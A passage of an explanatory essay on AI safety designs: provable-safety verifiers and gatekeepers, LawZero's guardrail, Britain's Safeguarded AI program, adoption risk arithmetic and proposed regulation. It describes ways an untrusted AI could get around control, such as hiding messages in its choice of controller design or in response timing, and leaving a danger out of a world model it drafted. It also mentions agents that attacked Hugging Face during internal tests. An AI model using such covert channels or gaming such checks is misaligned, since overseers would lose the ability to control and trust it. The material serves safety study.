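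Harm is much harder to define than voltage. The paper suggests giving each outcome a score between 0 and 1 and choosing a default score for what is normal in the situation. An action then causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a medical AI recommends a drug that leaves a patient at 0.4, when the default is 0.6 and another drug would have produced 0.8. The recommendation caused harm under this definition, but it would not have if the designers had set the default at 0.3. The definition is precise, but it leaves the hardest ethical decisions to whoever sets the scores and defaults. Dalrymple and colleagues call it only a starting point.

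Designers could use something easier to measure as a stand-in for harm, but that would bring back the problem of goal misspecification. They could also take the specification from an assistance game and require a proof that the system benefits its user. That proof would depend on the game's questionable assumptions about how people's behavior reveals what they want.

### The verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A weaker verifier might search thoroughly for failures, but nobody would know how many it had missed.

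Formal proofs are useful here because they are much easier to check than to find. A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, but a computer can check a given proof by going through it once. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes a 300-line program that can check proofs in all of mainstream mathematics. People can therefore rely on a proof from an AI system they don't trust, as long as they trust the program that checks it.

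Even so, a conventional proof about a neural network that controls a power grid may be too hard to find. *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's May 2026 plan for the British research program she directs, describes an alternative called a neural certificate. A certificate for the grid is a mathematical function whose value acts like the height of a ball rolling around in a bowl, which falls until the ball settles at the bottom. If the function's value falls at every step, wherever the grid starts, the grid must return to a stable state. AI can find the function, which is the hard part, and a simpler program can confirm that its value always falls.

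### Is proof the only path to control?

Dalrymple and colleagues present guaranteed safe AI as one part of a portfolio of safety research. Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro make a stronger claim, which is that provable safety is the only path to controllable advanced AI. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Gödel's completeness theorem says that any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms.
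2. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property of a computer system has no proof, there must be some way to violate it.
3. A sufficiently powerful AI may find that way, and will exploit it if the AI is malicious or a malicious person controls it.
4. Humanity therefore needs technology for which a safety proof exists.

They add that a clever adversary can manufacture evidence that a system is safe, but no adversary, however intelligent, can prove something false.

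The argument's weakness is that a proof can exist without anyone being able to find it, so a system could be safe even if nobody ever proves it. If a finite system is safe, someone could in principle prove it by listing every state the system can reach, but the list might be too long for any computer to store. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the axioms describe the real machine and its surroundings correctly. The argument still gives a good reason to distrust unproven systems that face a very capable attacker, but it doesn't show that every unproven system will fail.

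Tegmark and Omohundro want software that carries a proof of its own safety, and chips that run nothing else. They imagine a terrorist group using AI to design and release a virus. The design software, the chips running it, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each require a safety proof, so the attack could fail at any stage.

They also expect that most of the powerful systems people deploy this way would not be neural networks. They argue that neural networks are exceptionally good at learning, but that ordinary software could run what the networks have learned just as efficiently. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small demonstration in which an automated tool analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a Python program that did the same thing. The researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones that were not in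 the network's training data. The demonstration shows that the idea can work, but a language model is vastly more complicated than a network that adds numbers.

### The gatekeeper workflow

A gatekeeper is a verified component that lets through only those outputs of a powerful AI that are shown to be safe. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan for the British program, proposes using frontier AI to help draft the world model and specification, search for proofs, and train controllers that are easy to verify. For a power grid, the workflow could look like this:

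1. Engineers and AI assistants write a world model of the grid and a specification that limits the chance of a blackout. Human experts audit both.
2. A powerful, untrusted AI works in a sealed environment. It designs a small controller and writes a proof that the controller meets the specification.
3. A simple, trusted program checks the proof. If any step is invalid, nothing leaves the sealed environment.
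4. If the proof passes, operators install the controller. The powerful AI stays sealed in.
5. A monitor compares the grid's behavior with the world model. If the two diverge, a simpler backup controller takes over.

The AI's motives make no difference to whether its proof is valid. But it might hide a message in the controller, for example by choosing among many valid designs in a way that encodes instructions for someone outside. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is the only valid one. The AI could then either supply it or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 controllers were acceptable, the choice among them could convey

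log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits

so designers could trade some security for flexibility. They would also need to block other channels, such as the time the AI takes to answer.

Ammann also describes a way to avoid proving that the main controller will be safe forever. The verifier checks only that the backup could still rescue the system after the next step or two. If not, the backup takes over immediately. This makes the proof easier, but it requires a backup that people already have good reason to trust.

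### What a 1% guarantee covers

Suppose the proof shows that the grid controller has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a blackout at each step, provided it has not already caused one. With ε for the chance per step and *n* for the number of steps, the chance of a blackout is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

For 10,000 steps, this gives

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995

or just under 1%. If the controller acts once a minute, 10,000 steps take about a week. Over a year, the limit rises to about 41%. Keeping it at 1% for a whole year would require a chance of no more than about one in 50 million per step.

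Now suppose that the world model covers demand, weather and equipment faults, but nobody thought to include hackers who feed the controller false readings. If there is a 5% chance of such an attack during the week, and an attack would certainly cause a blackout, the total risk could be almost 6%. The proof would still be correct, because it concerns only what happens in the model. More generally,

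*P*(blackout) ≤ *P*(blackout while the model holds) + *P*(the model fails)

and the proof limits only the first term.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is one in 100,000 per step, the model has about a 9.5% chance of failing at some point during the 10,000 steps, far more than the 1% in the proof. Someone has to estimate the per-step chance from experience, which is a poor guide to events nobody has thought of.

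Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a warehouse robot that learns mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such routes as uncertified until the robot has better data. This helps when the system can detect that it has too little data, but a model can also be wrong about places that seem well covered by its data.

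A powerful optimizer makes such gaps more dangerous, as it does with mistakes in Bengio's guardrail. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that optimization can favor actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while most serious AI threats involve the physical world and people. Engineers used formal verification to check the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, eliminating every software failure would still leave a failure rate of roughly 40%.

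Biology is harder. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body's 36 trillion cells over several years. In 2022, an advanced simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Researchers would also need detailed measurements of the body to start the simulation.

Ammann replies that safety doesn't require such a precise prediction. To show that a virus can't infect people, researchers could check whether any of its proteins would help it enter a human cell, which means modeling only a tiny patch of the cell's surface. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but that is an acceptable result of being cautious. It would be a large improvement over simulating whole bodies, but it wouldn't cover every danger. Dickson notes that DNA can also do harm if someone inserts it directly into human cells,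 and a virus that can't infect people might still destroy crops.

Omohundro suggests an even simpler approach, in which a biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences and the proof would show only that the synthesizer can't make anything else. This looks much more feasible, but it is less ambitious than the 2023 paper's idea of design software that would produce only what was provably safe for humans. The safety of the listed sequences would still depend on the board's judgment.

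*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that a safety proof would remain relevant after the next revision of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are extremely reliable under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. Ammann limits the approach to AI that can't discover and exploit new physics, which excludes a superintelligence of unlimited ability.

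Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an accurate world model must be possible, because an AI system would need one to carry out a complicated plan to take over. But people might be unable to read the AI's model. A safety proof would also have to cover every possible plan, while the AI needs only one that works. Their better argument is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least puts them in writing, where critics can challenge them. This is an advantage over relying on tests alone, though the assumptions could still be false.

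### Neural networks, hardware and persuasion

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that nobody can usefully verify the billions of numbers inside even a small language model. Treating them as exact real numbers would simplify the mathematics, but computers round them, and the rounding can introduce errors.

Ammann and Omohundro largely agree. In their version, the verifier checks only the controller or program that the powerful AI produces, not the AI itself. This answers the objection for tasks that a small, verifiable product can perform, but not when people want the language model itself, for example to talk to customers or run a business. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary software will match machine learning at what machine learning does best.

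Perfect software can still run on faulty or compromised hardware. Attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their memory chips. Dickson adds that a buyer can't easily confirm that a machine matches the one described in the proof and has no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Supporters propose cryptographic identification and chips that erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them. These measures would make attacks harder, but the guarantee would then also depend on models of the hardware and of what an attacker can do to it.

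Persuasion is the hardest case, because a verifier would need a model of how people respond to arguments, flattery and threats, and a specification that separates manipulation from honest advice. Ammann says the approach isn't promising for chatbots, because language is too open-ended. The gatekeeper avoids the problem by preventing the powerful AI from talking to people. Limiting its messages to a few bits should make manipulation much harder, but it rules out most of what people now use AI for.

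### Restricting the guarantee to narrow tasks

Supporters therefore recommend starting with tasks that scientists understand well, such as balancing power grids, managing supply chains or replacing insecure software. Each guarantee would cover one task, but the same tools could produce guarantees for many. Replying to critics, Ammann argues that protecting software and infrastructure would also make society more resilient to dangerous AI built by others.

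Hatfield-Dodds complained that supporters talk about narrow, well-understood tasks when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about the urgent need for guarantees on powerful AI when they argue that it is important. He called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a working demonstration. Another critic asked what share of economically valuable work the gatekeeper could handle. A small share would leave companies with a strong reason to use unverified AI for everything else.

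The complaint about shifting between tasks is fair, but narrow guarantees could still be valuable. A verified grid controller would be safer than an unverified one, even if chatbots remained as risky as before. Hatfield-Dodds also says that monitoring a system after deployment would be pointless if engineers really had a guarantee. This objection is less convincing, because the guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate, and monitoring is meant to detect when it no longer is.

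### What changes when AI can write proofs

Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. Researchers needed an enormous effort to verify seL4, the small core of an operating system. In an American military research program, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained hacking attempts on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the work needed for a proof grew so quickly with the size of the software that few others could do the same.

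By 2026, AI systems could write difficult proofs that a computer can check. Proofs suit AI training unusually well because the checker reliably tests each attempt without human help, so a model can't earn reward by fooling a human rater into accepting an invalid proof. AI can do much of the expert labor that kept verification rare, which makes the objection that proofs take too much of it considerably weaker than it was in 2024.

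A proof that a program meets its specification does not ensure that the specification is right. Suppose a programmer asks for software that sorts a list of patients by age, and the specification requires only that the ages in the output never decrease. A program that deletes every patient and returns an empty list meets that specification. The programmer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same patients as the input. A similar omission could be much harder to notice in a specification for a power grid or a hospital.

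Ammann writes that as proofs become easy to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The British program, which has shifted its focus toward tools and cybersecurity, is therefore funding ways for people to inspect those assumptions. For instance, an AI assistant could show engineers a surprising situation that their specification permits, so they can decide whether they meant to permit it.

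Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs long before it helped much with world models and specifications, and that major help with those would come only with superintelligence, too late to be useful. The first part looks right so far, but the second is less certain because AI can already draft models and search for counterexamples, and experts can correct the drafts. However, nobody has a checker that can confirm that a model of a hospital or an economy includes everything important. Ammann acknowledges that the benefit of AI help depends on how reliable and aligned the AI assistants are. If the same AI wrote both the world model and the controller, it could leave out of the model the very danger that the controller would cause, and the proof would still pass.

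## Would a safer design help if others did not use it?

Suppose a company uses one of these designs to build an AI system that never escapes control. That system would not protect anyone from another company's AI. If a competitor trains an agent in the usual way and loses control of it, the catastrophe would affect everyone, including the careful company and its customers.

### A case with ten developers

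Some invented numbers show how much depends on adoption. Ten developers each build one powerful AI system. A system of conventional design has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, a system of safe design has a 0.1% chance, and the risks are independent. If *k* developers adopt the safe design, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.999ᵏ × 0.98¹⁰⁻ᵏ

| Developers using the safe design | Total risk | Risk from the conventional systems alone |
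|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 16.6% |
| 5 | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| 8 | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| 9 | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | – |

When eight developers have switched, most of the remaining risk comes from the two that have not. Making the safe design infallible would lower the total risk only from 4.7% to 4.0%, while persuading one more developer to switch would lower it to 2.9%.

Partial adoption still helps a lot here, since the first eight switches remove about three quarters of the risk. But that depends on the 2% figure, which Yudkowsky and Soares would put far higher. If each conventional system had a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 99% with two holdouts and 90% with one. Anyone who holds that view will see little value in a safer design until every developer uses it.

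Real risks would differ between developers and be correlated. The developers that refuse a safe design are probably the less careful ones, and if the two holdouts each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total would be about 10%. Developers also copy one another's methods, so their systems may share flaws. In the extreme case, where either every conventional system fails or none does, ten of them together carry the same 2% risk as one, and switching eight to the safe design removes almost none of it.

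The table also shows why a company might not want to switch first. It would pay the whole cost of switching, lower the total risk by less than two percentage points, and still face a 16.6% risk from the other nine.

More developers would mean a higher total risk. With twenty developers instead of ten, it would be 33% if all used the conventional design and 2% if all used the safe one. But Bengio told Wiblin that control of very powerful AI should be spread out, because he fears that one or two companies or governments could use it to build a dictatorship. Spreading control is much easier to defend if everyone who receives it also uses a safe design.

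### LawZero's plan

If LawZero built a safe model and did nothing else, it would be an eleventh developer in the example, and the total risk would rise from 18.3% to 18.4%. To reduce the risk, LawZero has to change what the other ten do or replace them.

LawZero started in June 2025 with about US$30 million from donors and later won a large grant from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) names LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation between the two countries. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources.

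On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero (LawZero, 2026). The Korea Times reports that the two governments are splitting the sum, which is about US$216 million. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that LawZero will open an office in Berlin and set up dedicated computing infrastructure with two Canadian data center companies, Hypertec and 5C.

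The Canadian and German commitment is large for a research group that had about 40 employees in July, but a frontier-scale Scientist AI would cost far more. In April, Bengio said it would cost billions and that companies, governments or philanthropists would have to provide the money. If it cost US$2 billion, the entire commitment would cover about a tenth.

LawZero therefore plans to begin with a guardrail for models that other companies have already built. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero's managers hope to work with developers such as Toronto-based Cohere, and that LawZero might eventually offer a completely new model as an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* names Claude and Google's Gemini among the systems the guardrail would monitor, and reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate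 its first working products in 2027.

Starting with a guardrail makes adoption easier, because a company can add one without replacing its own model. But the conventional agent stays in place, so the reduction in risk depends on how well the guardrail works. If all ten developers in the example kept their conventional systems and added a guardrail that prevented half of all catastrophes, the total risk would be 9.6%, about twice what it would be if eight of them had switched to the safe design.

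LawZero's leaders describe success in two ways. Sam Ramadori, who runs the organization with Bengio, told Patriquin that the staff would open champagne if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. Bengio described a more competitive goal in September, to "leapfrog the frontier models" of other countries, according to Be Giant's *How leaders of Canadian-made AI are working to dampen fears*. LawZero would need only a good idea that other companies copy to achieve Ramadori's version, but so far it doesn't have the money for the frontier-scale model that Bengio's would require.

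A safer design might also arrive too late. In the interview with Wiblin, Bengio considered what would happen if Scientist AI did not arrive fast enough, and said that with stakes this high it would be irrational not to try. That is a good reason to fund the work, but it doesn't make the work more likely to finish in time. If Amodei's September warning about swarms of agents taking over the internet within 6 to 12 months is right, a guardrail that LawZero first demonstrates in 2027 could come after the danger it is meant to prevent.

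### Britain's Safeguarded AI program

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Britain's publicly funded agency for ambitious research, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, its program on mathematical guarantees. The program began in 2024 under Dalrymple with plans for both the technical work and winning adoption. Researchers would show that frontier AI could do valuable work under a mathematical guarantee, for example in running energy networks or clinical trials. Those demonstrations would help build a consensus that nobody should deploy powerful AI except through a gatekeeper.

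Dalrymple set aside £18 million for a single nonprofit to develop the machine learning for this. ARIA offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they prepared full proposals. It canceled the competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed.

Dalrymple explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that AI companies, without the program's help, would soon produce many of the capabilities it needed. He also thought that ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. ARIA redirected the £18 million to mathematical tools for writing and checking proofs.

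This was fairly good news for the technical half of the plan, because ordinary commercial models were learning to do work that ARIA had expected to pay for. But the same progress hurt the other half. In a later update, the program reported that its planned demonstrations had relied partly on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which fast progress had disproved. Dalrymple and his colleagues had hoped to show that a gatekeeper was a much less risky way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service. Customers have less reason to accept the gatekeeper's restrictions when they can already buy the general service.

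The program dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids and turned to cybersecurity. In May 2026, Nora Ammann, who had taken over as director, published a new plan. She concluded that timely international agreement on Dalrymple's proposed gatekeeper workflow had become less likely, and that the program should concentrate on societal resilience. In practice, that means making software and infrastructure harder to damage, regardless of who built the AI used to attack them.

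Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can't easily dismiss this conclusion, because the people who reached it wanted the consensus and had money to pursue it. But it is one team's judgment, made before the Hugging Face attack and the September statements from AI company leaders. Those statements may have made some international agreement more likely, though they were about pacing and outside evaluators, not gatekeepers.

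Ammann still hopes that working systems with guarantees will change what engineers, regulators and standards bodies think is possible. The program ends in late 2027, so most of that change would have to come after its funding stops.

ARIA also has a way to spread its methods without any agreement. It plans to release the tools for free, and Dalrymple expects AI companies to use them in training. Companies would adopt the tools to get models that write more reliable code. But the same training could make their general-purpose models more capable, and nothing would oblige the companies to keep those models behind a gatekeeper.

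### Could a safer design compete?

Customers mostly want agents, which Bengio's safety proof does not yet cover. A gatekeeper has a similar problem, because it gives customers only the output of the most capable AI, not access to the AI itself. Russell's assistant is an agent, but it might interrupt its user with questions more often than a rival product would.

Switching would also be expensive, because a company that has already paid for a frontier model would have to pay for another. The new method need not cost more than the old one if, as Bengio argues, the company could reuse nearly all of its existing techniques and data, since Scientist AI mainly changes the training objective and the format of the data. But the company's best engineers would have to work on something that might fail. Wiblin suggested that if a leading company moved a fifth of its staff to Scientist AI and the method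 turned out badly, the company would fall behind its main competitor.

A company that is already behind has less to lose by betting on a safer design, and it could pull ahead if the bet succeeds. Bengio found this plausible when Wiblin raised it, but neither named a company that might try. Cohere looks like a candidate because it is well behind the American leaders, but its co-founder Aidan Gomez calls figures such as a 10% chance of extinction misleading and is more concerned about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Someone with those priorities might buy a guardrail but has less reason to rebuild the company's models to prevent a loss of control.

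Much of Bengio's case for adoption rests on the claim that honesty need not make a system less capable. LawZero goes further and says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the honesty that makes predictions useful also makes deception extremely unlikely. But this claim covers only the predictions, while customers buy the whole product. Even with a very accurate predictor, a guarded agent could be slower than its rivals because it checks every action, or less useful because it refuses too many harmless requests. Nobody can measure these drawbacks until LawZero has a working system.

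In April, Wiblin raised with Bengio the skeptical objection that companies would already be investing in Scientist AI if it were so capable. Bengio answered partly that he had not yet published the mathematics, and partly that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements. The paper appeared in the summer of 2026, so the objection now has somewhat more force. Bengio's second explanation is still reasonable, because a company that fears losing its lead within months may ignore a good idea that would take years to pay off. The lack of investment is therefore better evidence that companies expect no quick profit from Scientist AI than that the method doesn't work. The skeptics will have a much stronger case if companies still show no interest after LawZero has demonstrated a good small model.

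There is also some demand for safety itself. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said at the September announcement that billions of people would love to have safe and reliable AI. Patriquin reports that large insurers have been reluctant to cover losses caused by AI and cites a forecast that the market for AI trust, risk and security products will reach US$21 billion by 2035.

Most of this demand is for protection against ordinary failures. A bank will pay to stop an agent from leaking its customers' records, because the bank would bear the loss. It has much less reason to pay to reduce the chance of a worldwide catastrophe from 2% to 0.1%, since nearly all of the benefit would go to other people. Insurers could help by charging less for systems with a good guardrail, but no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe, so their prices would not reflect that risk.

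LawZero says its nonprofit status insulates it from market pressures that favor speed over safety. That status protects its research, but the companies it needs as customers still face those pressures. A law that applied to every company would remove the disadvantage of switching to a safer design first, and Bengio says all companies must comply with future restrictions.

### Using safe systems against unsafe ones

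A safe system could reduce the danger from other systems mainly by watching untrusted agents or protecting what they might attack.

A guardrail can watch an agent only if whoever runs the agent cooperates. One installed only on OpenAI's public products would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents were running in internal tests. Developers would need to use the guardrail from the first time they run a new model, including during training, when a delay on every action is the greatest burden.

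Some people would also deliberately reject a guardrail. Bengio told Wiblin that somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell an AI to fend for itself. Anyone who can download a model and run a private copy can do the same. A government or company that wanted to use AI to seize power would be very unlikely to install a guardrail that blocked its own orders.

Even if a developer agreed to use a guardrail, the guardrail might not be capable enough. To judge whether an action is dangerous, it has to predict what the action would lead to. Judging a plan is often easier than inventing one, so the guardrail may not need to be as capable as the agent. But a guardrail that LawZero trained for a small fraction of the cost of a frontier model might fail to detect that an apparently harmless piece of code is the first step of an attack.

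A major advantage of protecting the targets is that it doesn't require the consent of the people running the dangerous AI. In the earlier example, eight developers use the safe design and two do not. If better defenses prevented half of all catastrophes, whichever system would have caused them, the total risk would fall from 4.7% to 2.4% even if the two holdouts changed nothing.

This is roughly what Safeguarded AI now hopes to do. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send messages over dedicated wires but now send many over the internet, where attackers can reach them. Dalrymple's leading idea in November 2025 was a formally verified firewall to secure these connections. By late 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security software with computer-checked proofs. The teams would work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team would try to break into each system.

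Even if AI makes the proofs easy to produce, someone would still have to install the defenses on the systems that need them, and utilities often run old equipment for decades. Suppose a water company secures 18 of the 20 connections that an attacker could use. A human attacker with limited time might give up, but a swarm of AI agents could try all 20 and get in through one of the two unsecured connections.

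Verified software also can't stop an agent that persuades an employee to hand over a password. It would do nothing against a new pathogen, although LawZero expects Scientist AI to speed up scientific research, which might help with vaccines and treatments. It also wouldn't protect citizens from a government that used obedient AI against them. Such defenses are most useful against attacks like the one on Hugging Face, where agents break into computers through fixable flaws. They offer much less protection against a superintelligence, which could look for any route people had left undefended.

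## Can one rule both limit AI and require safer designs?

A law requiring every company to use a safer design would bind those that would otherwise refuse to switch. It would also limit AI development, because a company that couldn't meet the requirement would have to stop. Russell, Bengio and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute alongside Tegmark, have each proposed such a rule.

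### Russell's burden of proof

In a statement to the US Senate, Russell argued that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), developers or manufacturers already bear this burden of proof in high-risk industries with mature risk management. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same for AI above some threshold of risk or capability. Russell would apply the rule to development as well as sale. On a World Economic Forum podcast, he said that companies should not pursue general-purpose AI unless they already know how to keep control of it.

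In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell argues that if people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports that he gave a figure of about 1 in 100 million per year in testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, and compared it with the background risk from asteroids.

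People who build AI give much higher numbers. Their numbers below come from the same 2025 interview and from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

| Who | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's limit | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion per year | Acceptable risk of extinction |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | Over 10% within a decade | Extinction |
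| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Up to 20% | Catastrophe from AI |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | 10% | Catastrophic harm to humanity |

Most of these estimates have no time period, and they describe different outcomes. Hubinger's is the easiest to compare with Russell's limit. A 10% risk over ten years works out at

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05% per year

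which is about a million times the looser end of Russell's range and ten million times the stricter end. In a world of eight billion people, a risk of 1 in 100 million means 80 expected deaths a year, while Hubinger's estimate means about 84 million. Russell himself says that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which fits a 10% risk spread over a century.

These estimates are judgments, not measurements. Russell testified that putting a reliable percentage on the risk is very difficult, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any figure a wild guess and thinks a catastrophe from AI is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). This uncertainty currently helps developers, because nobody can prove that their systems are dangerous, but it would count against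 them under Russell's rule.

### Why the rule would act as a halt

No developer could show by testing that a system meets Russell's limit. Showing with 95% confidence that the annual risk is below 1 in 100 million would take about 300 million years of operation without a disaster. The evidence would have to come from the design, as it does when engineers calculate the risk of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves. But nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of a neural network.

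An argument from the design can also be wrong. Suppose a developer presents a proof that a system is perfectly safe, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the proof rests on a false assumption, and in that case the annual risk of extinction is 1%. The overall risk is then

0.001 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000

or a thousand times Russell's limit. Experts would have to be almost unimaginably sure of the proof before the system could pass. For any system that could plausibly cause extinction, the rule would therefore act as a halt now and perhaps for a very long time.

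Such a rule need not stop all AI systems. NDTV reports that Russell, at a 2026 summit in Delhi, asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. A system whose worst failure is a local blackout could then face a much looser limit, and a verified grid controller might meet it.

News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reports that Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence. He expects that a figure several companies agreed on would create the political will for global safety rules. The name refers to the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly accepted odds of less than one in three million that the first atomic bomb would set off a runaway reaction. Physicists could calculate those odds from known properties of atoms, whereas an AI company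 would have to guess most of its inputs and would have a strong financial reason to guess low.

### Behavioral red lines

In the 2024 talk on assistance games, Russell proposed a version that doesn't require estimating the risk of extinction. He thinks "safe" is too vague for a legal standard because it depends on context and culture. But some behavior is clearly unacceptable, and regulators could define it precisely enough for software to detect violations. His examples are AI systems that copy themselves without permission, break into other computers or advise terrorists on biological weapons. A developer would have to prove in advance that its system will not do these things. As a backup, the system might need an off switch and a violation detector that nobody can remove.

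The agents that attacked Hugging Face crossed one of these lines during internal tests, so the rule would have to apply before a company releases a product.

Compliance with some red lines would be much easier to prove than with others. To show that a system can't copy itself, a developer could try to verify the computer that contains it, without explaining the neural network. It is harder to prove that a system won't give advice on weapons, because the same chemistry lesson might go to a student or a terrorist, and the proof would have to cover everything a user could ask. A company that sells a general chatbot would probably be unable to provide that proof for years.

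Russell answers that the companies chose a technology about which nobody can make confident statements. He imagines an aviation industry that bred giant birds instead of building airplanes. The birds ate their passengers or dropped them in the ocean, so the regulator refused to certify the birds, and the industry lobbied to abolish the regulations. On this view, the rule stops only a kind of AI that can't meet it, not AI in general.

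Russell suggests one kind that might, a formal oracle. It would only choose the next valid step in a mathematical argument, so it could only report true consequences of what people had told it. Russell calls this a possible "third option" if the alternatives were shutting AI down or driving off a cliff. It could be very useful in engineering and mathematics, but it wouldn't hold a conversation or run a business, and its conclusions would be only as reliable as the facts people supplied.

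### Is that a ban?

Russell signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, but Hardin reports that Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a safety requirement.

Requiring AI systems to meet a safety standard is not the same as banning them, just as a new medicine isn't banned because regulators haven't approved it yet. A fixed-term moratorium ends on a set date, whatever researchers have learned by then, while a safety requirement stops restricting a company once that company meets it. The requirement also gives companies a reason to pay for safer designs, since the first to qualify would have the market to itself until another did.

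But regulators approve medicines every year, whereas nobody knows how to get a superintelligence approved, so for a company deciding what to build now, the requirement has the same effect as a ban. The statement also requires strong public support before the prohibition is lifted, a condition Russell's description leaves out. Without that support, even a perfectly safe superintelligence would remain illegal.

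He does accept that governments have to impose the rule. He believes the heads of the main AI companies would each like to disarm, but that a chief executive who did so alone would lose ground to competitors and then be ousted by investors, according to *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026).

### Aguirre's line between tools and agents

In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre (2023) argued against developing superhuman general-purpose AI. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* gives a test for what to forbid. He says the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and on the essay's website he proposes that nobody build systems with all three until people can guarantee that those systems are secure.

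Anything that lacks at least one of the three properties is "Tool AI", which developers could still build. One chapter, Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, gives examples of the least risky kinds:

- A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, but neither general nor very capable.
- A small language model is general, but neither autonomous nor very capable.
- AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is very capable but narrow.

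Systems with two of the properties would be legal but need much more care. Aguirre compares a tool to a chainsaw, which can still hurt people, and a forbidden system to a pet tiger. To the extent that a tool acts on its own, he wants a guarantee that limits what it can do, with a numerical chance of failure and a reason to believe that number. His proposal therefore requires safer designs as well as limiting AI. He hopes that formal verification will eventually provide such guarantees, for example by proving that people can always shut a system down.

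Scientist AI would be highly general and intelligent but not autonomous, so it would be legal under this test. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the same predictor can become part of an agent. A regulator who examined only the neural network therefore could not tell the legal tool from the illegal agent.

The regulator would have to examine how people use the network. Suppose a hospital uses a predictor to rank treatments, and a doctor approves each one. The hospital then lets software order routine blood tests without a doctor's approval, and later lets it adjust doses. The predictor hasn't changed, but the whole system has become more autonomous at each step. An inspector could check what the software may do without approval, how long it runs unattended and whether it can spend money or reach the internet.

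Even a rule that a person must approve every action could become a formality. Someone who approves 2,000 actions in an eight-hour shift has about 14 seconds for each, and a tired employee may click "yes" without reviewing the action.

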